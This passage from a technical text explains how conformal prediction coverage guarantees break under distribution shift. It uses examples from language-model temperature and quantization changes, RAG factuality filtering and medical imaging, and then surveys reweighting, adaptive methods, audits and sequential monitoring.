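A hospital can lose the coverage guarantee by running the same trained model differently, even if its patients and their diseases stay the same. The simplest example is a change in temperature, a number T by which software divides the model's raw outputs before applying softmax. This is equivalent to raising each softmax value to the power 1/T and rescaling the values to sum to 1. The model looks more confident when T is below 1 and less confident when T is above 1.

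Take the harder scan from the first section. The tool's cut-off, a softmax value of 0.06, comes from calibration at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature in use | Softmax values | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.002 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.37, 0.25, 0.17, 0.11, 0.09 | 5 |

If the third diagnosis is correct, the tool finds it at the calibrated setting but misses it at 0.5. The diagnoses have the same ranking in all three rows, so testing the tool's accuracy would show no difference.

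Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) name and measure this kind of break in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. Let F_c be the distribution of the correct answer's nonconformity score when the model runs with settings c. Inference-time model shift occurs if F_c ≠ F_c′ for two settings c and c′, even though the cases and the trained model are the same. If calibration uses c and deployment uses c′, the calibration scores and new scores follow different distributions, so a new score is no longer equally likely to hold every rank.

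The experiments covered eight small language models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Mistral-7B, on four benchmarks where the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. MMLU-Pro has difficult exam questions, CommonsenseQA has everyday ones, DBPedia-14 asks for the category of a text, and MobileActions asks which function a phone assistant should call. Each model ran with all 12 combinations of three numerical precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and a 4-bit format called nf4) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). Operators often lower the precision (quantization) to save memory. The score was 1 minus the softmax value, and the target coverage was 90%.

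For their main comparison, Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployment at nf4 precision and a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated once with those settings and once with each of the other eleven. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Matched calibration | Mean of the eleven mismatched calibrations | Each model's worst calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
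| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The 50.8% is an average of eight worst cases, the lowest of which was 44.3%, for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating with the deployed settings restored coverage (the matched column), so the method does not fail on these models in general.

The failure would also be hard to notice in use. On MMLU-Pro, the average list shrank from 7.1 answers with matched calibration to 4.0 with mismatched calibration, so anyone watching only list length would have concluded that the model had become more precise.

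These figures don't estimate the coverage a typical operator would lose, because the deployment temperature was the lowest of the four, where the models were most sensitive to a mismatch. The eleven alternatives also include calibrating at temperature 2 and deploying at 0.5. Averaged over all four deployment temperatures at nf4 precision, MMLU-Pro coverage was 84.2% for the mean mismatch and 71.9% for the worst. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that precision and temperature can each cause the problem alone. Their averages don't show this, because each fixes only the precision or temperature used in deployment, while both still vary across the calibration settings. The models are also small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones, though the softmax arithmetic does.

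The effect varied widely between models, and coverage sometimes rose. On DBPedia-14, mean mismatched coverage was lowest for Qwen2.5-3B, at 79.5%, and highest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 94.6%, compared with 90.8% when Qwen2.5-7B was matched. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory of when coverage will fall or rise.

Part of the pattern may arise because lowering the temperature raises the softmax value of the leading answer and reduces the values of answers far behind it. On a hard benchmark, the threshold tends to fall among cases where the correct answer is far behind, so a lower temperature pushes correct answers off the list. On an easy one, it can fall among cases where the correct answer leads, so a lower temperature adds correct answers to the list. The per-model results fit this account. In six model–benchmark pairs, the matched lists averaged fewer than one answer, so the threshold was strict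 enough to leave some lists empty. Mean coverage under mismatch fell by at most one percentage point in those six pairs, and it rose by almost four in two of them.

Context can also change the scores. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when language models saw peers unanimously state a wrong answer. A scan tool that reads the referral letter along with the image might have a similar weakness if its calibration cases did not include letters.

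### Shifts in the filtering of false claims

Developers of language models also use conformal methods to remove false statements from an answer. The software splits the answer into claims, scores how well each is supported, and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers find the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim for each calibration question, then rank these cut-offs in the usual way. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the claims left in a new answer are true.

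*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives a reference text along with the question. The paper used requests for short biographies, 1,050 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 questions that people had typed into search engines.

In one experiment, three small open models wrote the test answers, and the calibration claims came either from the same model's answers to 50 questions or from an existing set of 50 examples written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest in mathematics.

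This experiment changed both the model that wrote the claims and the source of the labels. Human annotators had labelled the GPT-4 examples, whereas Chen and colleagues labelled their own with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. In a check on 200 claims, gpt-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The result may therefore reflect both changes. Calibration sets of 50 are also small enough for chance differences between them to affect the result. A modest shortfall from one such set would be weak evidence, but the failures recurred with all three models.

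In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues left the calibration data unchanged and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully true answers dropped sharply as the proportion of replaced claims rose. In mathematics, it fell quickly even at 10%.

A simplified calculation shows why this guarantee is so sensitive to the number of false claims in each answer. Suppose a filter removes each false claim with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If every answer contains one false claim, 90% of the filtered answers are entirely true, but if every answer contains three, only 0.9³, or about 73%, are. The filter is equally good at removing individual false claims in both cases, but the guarantee requires every claim left in an answer to be true.

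Chen and colleagues also put false claims into the calibration data. When they replaced 25% of the claims in the test answers with false ones, doing the same to 25% of the calibration claims brought the results back to the target, but replacing only 10% left them far below it. This fix therefore requires knowing in advance how often the model will be wrong, and even then it left many more answers empty.

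### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of the cases in deployment, where a case is a scan together with its correct diagnosis. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the calibration cases are independent draws from P, and the new case is an independent draw from Q, then

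coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

The proof starts with a fixed calibration set, which also fixes the threshold. Whether the list contains the correct diagnosis then depends only on the new case, so the probability that it does is at most d(P, Q) lower under Q than under P. This holds for every calibration set, and the average probability under P is at least 1 − α, so the average under Q is at least 1 − α − d(P, Q).

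If the distance is 0.05, the scan tool's coverage is guaranteed to be at least 90% − 5% = 85%. A distance of 0.05 means that replacing 5% of the cases in the old population could turn it into the new one. In the worst case, the tool would have covered every case that was removed and would miss every replacement, increasing misses from 100 to 150 per 1,000 patients.

The same loss is subtracted from every target, so the limit on misses rises by a far larger factor when the target is strict. With the same distance of 0.05, a 99% target guarantees only 94%, so the limit rises from 10 to 60 misses per 1,000. With a 99.9% target, it rises from 1 to 51. Someone who needs a very low miss rate therefore gains little from a stricter target unless they also have good reason to think the populations are nearly identical.

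The bound can be close to actual coverage or far below it. When the share of ill patients rose from 12% to 30% in the two-label example, the distance was 0.18, so the bound was 72%. Actual coverage was 75%. When the share of hard scans rose from 20% to 60%, the distance was 0.40, so the bound was 50%. Actual coverage was 80% because the tool still handled most hard scans correctly.

Barber and others proved a more general version in 2023 that allows for drift and for cases that depend on one another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, extend it to calibration cases with unequal weights chosen from the data. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the general form is

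coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) × Σᵢ d(S, Sⁱ).

Here S is the sequence of n calibration scores followed by the new score, and Sⁱ is the same sequence with the new score and the ith calibration score swapped. The quantity d is the distance between the distributions of the two sequences. If the scores are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution, so the loss is zero. If the data drift, swapping the new score with an older one usually changes the distribution more than swapping it with a recent one.

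### Why the distance is rarely known

Both forms of the bound depend on the correct answers in deployment, and the tool is used because nobody has those answers yet. Lin and colleagues point out that the distance therefore cannot be estimated in practice. A hospital that collected confirmed diagnoses for a sample of new patients could simply count how often the lists missed the correct diagnosis, which measures coverage directly instead of bounding it.

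Labels would not be enough to estimate the distance between populations of scans. Two samples of detailed images share no identical images, even if they come from the same hospital, so a direct comparison would suggest that the populations have nothing in common. A program trained to tell old cases from new ones can show that the distance is at least a certain size, but if it fails to tell them apart, the difference may be too subtle for that program to detect. The bound requires an upper limit on the distance, which is much harder to obtain.

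The bound depends only on the distance between the score distributions. This helps somewhat, because scores are single numbers and the distance between their distributions is never larger than the distance between the distributions of full cases. But computing the correct answer's score still requires knowing the correct answer.

The bound is more useful for inferring the minimum size of a shift from a measured loss of coverage. If coverage was 90% under calibration conditions and is 44.3% in use, as for the DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, the two score distributions must be at least 0.457 apart. Stable coverage, however, doesn't prove that no shift has occurred.

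### When coverage survives a shift

Coverage depends only on the share of correct answers whose scores fall on each side of the threshold. Scans from a new hospital can look quite different and still leave that share unchanged. The scores may be unaffected, or some may rise past the threshold while equally many fall below it. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that, for language models, a change in the questions matters to the extent that it changes the scores, and that questions from very different subjects can produce similar scores.

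Their experiments, run to test a method for correcting such shifts, include cases where coverage held and cases where it failed. They took multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, then calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs. They repeated this for 16 open models with a 90% coverage target. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several models, the median was also below 90%, so more than half of the pairs missed the target. For the other models, at least half of the pairs reached it.

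A median slightly below 90% is weak evidence that the shift reduced coverage, because coverage from a single calibration set falls below its target about half the time even without any shift. Lin and colleagues had 10,000 questions, or nearly 600 per subject on average. With that many calibration cases, chance typically moves coverage by one or two percentage points. Chance can't explain the pairs that fell well below the target, so they are better evidence that changing the subject reduced coverage.

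Coverage also survived on MobileActions, where it fell by less than half a point on average. But six of the eight models had at least one calibration setting that took their coverage below 90%, and an operator could not have known beforehand from the benchmark which setting that was.

Whether coverage holds in one system is also a poor guide to whether it will hold in another. In the experiment with GPT-4's claims, some of the scoring methods that Chen and colleagues tried kept factuality at the target when the model was Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many true claims along with the false ones. These methods used small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. When Chen and colleagues switched to Llama-3.2-3B, the same methods missed the target. Similarly, a vendor's report that coverage held at one new hospital shows that it can hold after a move, but a hospital with different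 patients or settings would need its own labelled cases to check whether it holds there.

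## Correcting for change and checking coverage after release

A clinic that expects its patients to differ from the 999 calibration cases can ask for a threshold adjusted for the difference. It can also label some of its own cases after release and count the misses. Every method of adjusting for a difference replaces the assumption of exchangeability with another assumption.

| Method | What it relies on instead of exchangeability | What the clinic must supply |
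|---|---|---|
| Weighted calibration | Only the mix of inputs, or only the mix of labels, has changed, and by known ratios | Enough unlabelled cases to estimate the ratios |
| Robust calibration | The new distribution is within a stated distance of the old one | A defensible figure for that distance |
| Calibration for a class of shifts | The change in the mix of inputs belongs to a class chosen in advance | The features that might become more or less common |
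| Calibration for the worst known setting | Every setting in use is on the list | Labelled cases run under each setting |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing about the data, but the guarantee covers only a long-run average | The correct answer soon after each prediction |

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Take the earlier example, in which 20% of the calibration hospital's scans are hard and 60% of the clinic's. Hard scans are three times as common at the clinic (0.6/0.2) and easy ones half as common (0.4/0.8). Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed counting each calibration case in proportion to this number, called the likelihood ratio. If w(x) is the ratio for input x, the threshold for a new scan x is the smallest score s for which

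(sum of w(Xᵢ) over calibration cases with Sᵢ ≤ s) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary rule. The proof adapts the rank argument by giving each of the 1,000 cases a chance of being the new one that is proportional to its ratio, rather than an equal chance. The threshold then has to cover cases whose chances add up to 90%.

Tibshirani and colleagues first tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing sections). In each of 5,000 random splits, they resampled test cases to change the distribution of two of the five features. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases before this change and 82.2% after it. Weighting restored average coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split. Because they had designed the shift themselves, they could use the exact ratios, which a clinic cannot do.

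The extra variation arises because a few heavily weighted cases determine most of the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw². With 799 easy calibration scans weighted by 0.5 and 200 hard ones weighted by 3, this gives about 500, so the weighting effectively halves the size of the clinic's calibration set.

Larger ratios can make the lists useless. Suppose one type of scanner took five of the 999 calibration scans but takes 60% of the clinic's. Its ratio is about 120, and a new scan from it carries 10.7% of the total weight. The calibration scans carry the other 89.3%, which is less than the required 90%, so the tool lists every diagnosis for most of the clinic's patients. If the scanner took none of the calibration scans, the ratio is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

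To estimate the ratios, the clinic can train a classifier to tell its own scans from the hospital's, which requires no diagnoses. If the training data has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a scan a 75% chance of coming from the clinic, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This works for a few features, but Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible for the raw text of language-model prompts, which has too many dimensions for any realistic amount of data. They instead convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and cap the weight of the new case. In their tests across subjects, this raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. Some pairs of subjects still fell short of 90%, and the method's theorem guarantees only the target coverage minus an unknown distance. Lin and colleagues warn against taking the larger sets as a sign that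 the model itself has become reliable.

Even exact ratios guarantee only marginal coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a guarantee for the one calibration set in hand requires a stricter target level. How much stricter depends on the method of proof. In one of the paper's examples, a small group is 21 times as common in deployment as in calibration, and the ratio for everyone else is 0.99. A bound based on the largest ratio divides the effective size of the calibration set by 21, so 999 cases would count as about 48, even though almost all of them have a weight close to 1.

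Weighting by inputs corrects only for covariate shift. Under label shift, the weights should depend on the diagnosis instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method in which the tool tests each candidate diagnosis using the ratio for that diagnosis. This method requires the disease rates at the clinic. If scans and diagnoses both change in unknown ways, the ratio depends on both the scan and the diagnosis, and nobody can estimate it without labelled cases from the clinic.

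### Choosing in advance which shifts to cover

Robust methods do not use the ratios and protect against every shift up to a stated size. If the total variation distance from the previous section is at most 0.05, a tool calibrated at 95% covers at least 90% of the clinic's cases, so developers who want 90% coverage use the 950th smallest score instead of the 900th. For 99% coverage they would have to calibrate at 104%, which is impossible, so the tool would have to list every diagnosis. Cauchois and others worked out a version for f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. As Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, that setting includes no data from which to estimate the size of the shift. The developers must therefore use their judgment to set the limit, and the guarantee may not hold if the actual shift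 is larger.

Developers can often say which features might become more or less common more easily than they can quantify the total change. For example, if the tool has at least 90% coverage in each of five age bands, its overall coverage stays at or above 90% when only the mix of those bands at the clinic changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage for every input would give coverage under every change in the mix of inputs. That is impossible to guarantee for detailed inputs, but developers can aim for a weaker guarantee, such as the one for age bands.

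The method for overlapping groups described earlier (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) lets developers choose a set of functions of the inputs, such as age and an indicator for each scanner. Coverage then holds for every shift whose likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of those functions. If body weight is not among them, a clinic with heavier patients may fall outside the guarantee. The method also does not protect against a change in how a disease looks. Adding functions covers more shifts, but with a fixed number of calibration cases it tends to make the lists longer or less stable.

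Sometimes the developers can list the possible settings, as with numerical precision and temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately under each setting and use the largest threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% under every listed setting and any mixture of them. On MMLU-Pro, with the same deployment as in their main comparison, this gave average coverage of 91.9%. The average list had 7.5 answers, compared with 7.1 when calibration matched the deployment. The increase was small because that deployment was one of the most demanding settings for most models on that benchmark. Lists grew more for Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, from 3.5 labels to 6.0.

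Pooling the calibration cases from all 12 settings works less well than using the largest threshold. Pooling gives the right average coverage only if deployment uses the same mixture of settings, and on MMLU-Pro it covered 68.6% in this deployment. The largest threshold has no guarantee for settings outside the 12, so an operator who later lowers the temperature to 0.25 would need to calibrate again.

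### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, does not require anyone to describe the shift. The tool lengthens its lists after a miss and shortens them slightly after a hit. It does this by replacing the permitted miss rate α with a working rate αₜ, which sets the threshold for patient t. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the list for patient t missed the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

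The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T patients, the working rate has moved from its starting value α₁ by γ × (αT − number of misses). It can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the tool lists every diagnosis and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. Above 1 the list is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. Rearranging gives

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

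The argument doesn't rely on randomness, so it holds for any sequence of patients. But the bound can be weak for realistic values. With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, it is 0.91/10, or about 9 percentage points. It takes 9,100 patients to reduce it to one percentage point.

Over the first 1,000 patients, the working rate can fall only from 0.1 to just below 0, which allows about 11 misses more than the expected 100. It can rise from 0.1 to about 1, which allows about 90 fewer. The 9 points therefore apply to a tool that misses too rarely. But after a period with so few misses, the working rate is close to 1 and the lists are nearly empty, so the tool could miss about 200 of the next 1,000 patients without violating the guarantee.

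A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the lists erratic. With γ = 0.1, the bound for 1,000 patients is one percentage point, but two misses in a row at the start would make the tool list every diagnosis for the next eight patients. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it was fairly stable but still followed the shifts they saw. Their theory suggests larger steps when the best working rate changes quickly, though nobody knows beforehand how quickly it will.

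*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A tool that listed every diagnosis for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth would meet a 90% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues studied a closely related method that moves the threshold itself up after a miss and down after a hit. They report that with a constant step size, the chance of covering the next case swings close to 0 and close to 1 infinitely often, even if the data are independent and never shift. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the scores settle, coverage settles at the target, but small steps also make the method slow to respond to a late shift.

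In their main real-data example, Gibbs and Candès predict how much a stock's price will move the next day. They used a standard volatility model, refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over 500-day windows. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, coverage with a fixed working rate fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a 10% rate. They displayed four of the twelve stocks they tested because the fixed method clearly failed on those four, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. This is good evidence that the adaptive method can follow a severe shift, at least when coverage is measured over two years of trading at a time.

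Correct answers also take longer to arrive in medicine than for stock prices, which are known the next day. If a biopsy takes six weeks, the tool keeps using an old working rate until the result comes back. Missing answers are a bigger problem than late ones. Suppose half of all misses are never discovered because the patients went home, and the software records them as hits. The updates then bring the recorded miss rate to 10%, while the true rate approaches 20%.

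### Auditing a sample of labelled cases

However the threshold was set, a clinic can measure coverage by obtaining the correct diagnosis for a sample of its own patients. The sample should be drawn at random from everyone the tool was used on in a recent period. Cases that already have a confirmed diagnosis are easier to collect but can be badly misleading. For example, the two-label tool described earlier called 500 patients "healthy", 100 of them wrongly, and gave the other 500 both labels. If only the patients with both labels had further tests, an audit of test results would find no misses.

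Suppose the clinic labels 200 randomly chosen patients. If coverage is exactly 90%, it should expect 20 misses, with a standard deviation of about 4. The clinic has to decide beforehand how many misses will raise an alarm. The table gives the chance of an alarm for four such thresholds, assuming independent cases.

| Misses that raise an alarm | Coverage still 90% (false alarm) | Coverage down to 85% | Coverage down to 80% |
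|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | 10% | 81% | over 99% |
| 28 or more | 4.3% | 68% | 99% |
| 30 or more | 1.6% | 53% | 97% |
| 33 or more | 0.3% | 30% | 91% |

In an audit of 200 cases with an alarm at 28 misses, the false-alarm rate is below the customary 5%, but the audit fails to detect a fall in coverage to 85% about one time in three. That fall means 50% more misses, so an audit of this size that raises no alarm is only modest reassurance. With 400 cases and an alarm at 51 misses, the false-alarm rate is about the same and the chance of detecting the fall is about 91%.

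A random sample may include too few cases from a small group to measure coverage well for that group. If 12% of patients are ill, 200 cases include about 24 ill patients, and two or three misses among them would be normal at 90% coverage. A clinic that cares most about missed illness should sample ill patients separately. It can't identify them all in advance, but it can take extra cases from the patients the tool called healthy, then weight the results by how common each kind of output is.

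An alarm also does not prove that anything has changed. Chance in the original calibration draw could have left the scan tool with a true coverage of 88% from the first day. An alarm set at 28 misses would then go off in 22% of audits. Auditing the tool at the calibration hospital before it moves would help distinguish an unlucky threshold from a real shift.

Each additional audit adds another chance of a false alarm. If the clinic labels 200 new patients every month and coverage stays at 90%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.957¹², or about 41%. Raising the alarm threshold to 33 misses reduces this to about 3%. Each monthly audit then has only a 30% chance of catching a fall to 85%, though a lasting fall has about an 89% chance of triggering an alarm within six months. Checking a running total after every patient and stopping at the first bad-looking number raises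 the false alarm rate in the same way.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Sequential tests let the clinic look at the data as often as it likes. The clinic bets imaginary money against the assumption, using bets that are fair or unfavorable if the assumption is true. If the assumption is true and the clinic starts with 1 unit, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, by Ville's inequality. The clinic can therefore check its balance after every patient and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

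One suitable bet for coverage itself multiplies the balance by 1.5 after a miss and by 0.944 after a hit. If the miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the bet is fair. If coverage is 85% from the start, the balance takes about 250 labelled cases on average to reach 20.

A conformal test martingale instead tests exchangeability through bets against it. "Martingale" is the mathematical term for a gambler's balance in a fair game. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the test as follows.

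1. For each new case, compute the score of the correct answer, then the share of all scores so far, including this one, that are at least as high. This share is the conformal p-value. A value of 0.05 means that only 5% of scores have been as bad.
2. Multiply the balance by a function of the p-value that averages at most 1 when all ranks are equally likely. One simple choice is (1 − p/2)/0.75, which is 1.3 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.67 for a p-value of 1.
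3. Raise an alarm if the balance reaches 20.

If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, these p-values are independent, even though they reuse the same data. This independence keeps the bets fair. A run of twelve p-values of 0.05 would raise the balance from 1 to about 23.

An alarm from this test is evidence that the data are not exchangeable. Coverage may still be fine, so the alarm means something different from one in a coverage audit. The simple bet above wins only when scores get worse, so it would not detect a shift towards better ones. *WATCH* (2025) develops a version for deployed AI systems that uses weighted p-values. If the weights correctly account for a change in the mix of inputs, that change no longer counts as evidence, and an alarm indicates something that reweighting has not corrected.

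Shifts that come late take longer to detect. With the coverage bet above, the balance would fall to about 0.00002 after 1,000 patients at exactly 90% coverage. If coverage then fell to 85%, the alarm would take around 1,100 further cases instead of 250. Resetting the balance every month avoids this, but each month then adds a separate chance of a false alarm.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a further problem with the standard conformal test. New scores join the pool against which the test ranks later ones, so bad scores eventually look normal and the evidence of a shift weakens. A recent alternative compares every new score with a fixed reference set and applies a penalty for that set's limited size. But its usual betting strategy adapted poorly to late changes. In experiments, the median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unchanged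 cases. A test that performed well in a short pilot may therefore be slow to detect a shift in a system that has run without trouble for years.

### When diagnoses are late or missing

Audits and tests of coverage both use the correct diagnosis, which can arrive late or never. If confirmation takes three months, an alarm in June concerns patients from March, and the clinic has used the tool on everyone since then. Suppose an audit of 200 patients finds 162 hits and 18 misses, and the other 20 patients cannot be traced. Coverage is 90% if they are left out, but it could be anywhere from 81%, if all 20 were misses, to 91%, if all were hits. Only that range requires no assumptions about why those patients are missing.

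In the meantime, the clinic can monitor measures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the distribution of the highest softmax value, the length of the lists, and the mix of scanners and ages. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* treats such checks on inputs as an early warning that can lead to retraining, more data collection or human review. The clinic should investigate if lists get shorter as well as if they get longer, because lists got shorter when coverage was lost on MMLU-Pro.

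These checks can miss some changes, and better statistics can't fix that. If a disease starts to look like a harmless condition, the scans as a group may look the same as before while the correct diagnoses change. The extreme case is a disease absent from the calibration set. In *CP-POL + PPI*, Ngnie studies systems whose calibration data contain only some of the possible labels and proves that no test based on inputs alone can detect the missing labels without further assumptions about how they differ. A clinic that relies on unlabelled monitoring therefore still needs to confirm some diagnoses.

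### How bank regulators count misses

Bank regulation has used a rule of this kind since the 1990s. Banks that use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements estimate, for each trading day, a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. This is a 99% coverage claim. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, has banks compare these estimates with their results over about 250 trading days and count the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger than the estimate. Its current market-risk standard, with an implementation date of January 2023, applies a multiplier to the capital calculated with the model.

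| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70, rising to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3% |

The 1996 version had the same zones, with multipliers from 3 to 4. Countries adopt the committee's standards on their own timetables, so the older figures apply in each country until it adopts the current standard. Under the current standard, if a single trading desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulator's standard formula.

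If days are independent, as the table assumes, a bank's model that misses twice as often as claimed still has a 44% chance of a green result, and an accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving green. Because no single cut-off would separate the two well, the committee imposes a moderate penalty in the amber zone, where the evidence is ambiguous. It presumes that the model is at fault only at ten or more exceptions, which an accurate model would produce about once in 4,000 years of testing.

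A clinic could copy this design with the numbers from its own audit. Up to 27 misses in 200 would require no action, 28 to 32 would require another 200 labelled cases, and at 33 or more, doctors would stop relying on the lists until someone found the cause. The Basel rule works partly because the bank knows the consequence before the count begins and a supervisor outside the bank can enforce it.

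The rule also has weaknesses that would affect a clinic. It ignores the size of exceptions, so a loss just over the estimate counts the same as a ruinous one. It also ignores their timing, so ten exceptions in two weeks of a crisis count the same as ten spread over the year, although the two patterns suggest different faults. And while banks know the result of every trading day by the evening, a clinic may never learn what was wrong with a patient it sent home.

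## From a covered answer to a safe outcome

A tool can cover a patient who then comes to harm. Suppose the scan tool lists three diagnoses, the correct one is third, and the doctor treats the first. This patient counts as covered. The tool can also miss harmlessly, for example by listing one type of benign cyst when the patient has another that needs no treatment either. With α as the permitted miss rate,

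P(harm) = P(harm and miss) + P(harm and covered) ≤ α + P(harm and covered).

Suppose the tool misses 100 of 1,000 patients and covers the other 900. If 40 of the missed patients and 30 of the covered patients come to harm, the overall harm rate is 7%. Calibration keeps the number of misses near 100 on average, but it does not limit how many covered patients are harmed. That number could be 300 instead of 30 with the same coverage.

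Readers can check whether a guarantee bears on safety by writing out in full the event whose probability it bounds: what counts as one case, which cases the rate applies to, and what makes a case a success. They can then look for cases that count as successes but still end badly. If such cases are easy to find, the coverage figure needs to be supplemented with other evidence.

### What it means to cover a radiotherapy plan

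A radiotherapy plan sets how much radiation each part of the body will receive, and must destroy the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Some software uses a scan with the tumour and organs outlined to predict the dose that a plan would give each voxel (a small cube of the three-dimensional image). Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, put intervals around such predictions for patients with head-and-neck cancer. They averaged the predictions of 16 neural networks trained on the same 200 patients. On 100 other patients, the mean error was 2.5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), compared with a prescribed tumour dose of up to 70 Gy.

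Each image has about two million voxels, but voxels from the same patient are not exchangeable cases, so the guarantee does not apply if developers pool them all to set one threshold. Brodeur and colleagues therefore give each patient a single score, defined in one of two ways. The first is the largest error in any voxel of the patient's body. With a 90% target, this score gives at least a 90% chance that every interval for a new patient contains the true dose. The second is the error that 90% of the patient's voxels do not exceed, which gives at least a 90% chance that 90% or more of a new patient's intervals contain the true dose.

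Across 25 random splits of the 100 patients, half for calibration and half for testing, both versions came within about one percentage point of their target coverage on average. The table gives the median interval width in Gy, within a possible range of 0 to 80.

| Region | Every voxel | 90% of voxels | Every voxel, one threshold per region | 90% of voxels, one threshold per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
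| Organs at risk | 56.1 | 17.9 | 36.5 | 15.4 |
| Tumour target | 45.5 | 17.9 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| Rest of the body | 43.9 | 17.7 | 43.9 | 19.2 |

An interval 56 Gy wide gives little help in deciding whether a plan will spare an organ. The intervals are this wide because one bad voxel determines a patient's score and the resulting threshold applies everywhere, so almost 100% of individual voxels were covered. Brodeur and colleagues also tried scaling the intervals by the disagreement among their 16 networks, which made the every-voxel version worse. In organs at risk, the median width reached 80 Gy, the entire range, because a single voxel with a large error and little disagreement can raise the threshold for every patient.

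The 90% version is narrower because it permits more errors. For nine patients in ten, up to 10% of the voxels may fall outside their intervals by any amount, and for the tenth patient, any number of voxels may. The missed voxels can also be clustered. The spinal cord makes up far less than 10% of the imaged body, so the intervals could be wrong throughout the cord and the patient would still count as covered.

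Brodeur and colleagues found nothing like this in the regions they measured. With a single threshold, average voxel coverage was 96% in organs at risk, 99% in the tumour target and 94% elsewhere. But "organs at risk" combines up to seven organs, and a good average for the group could hide a poor result for a small one. Setting a separate threshold for each region gives each its own guarantee. But each guarantee also has its own 10% miss rate, so all three might hold together for only 70% of patients.

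The "true dose" in these guarantees is the dose in one reference plan. The images in the dataset came from real patients, but *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) explains that the plans are synthetic, generated by a published automated planning method. The intervals therefore cover the dose that method would have planned for a patient, which may differ from the dose a doctor would choose.

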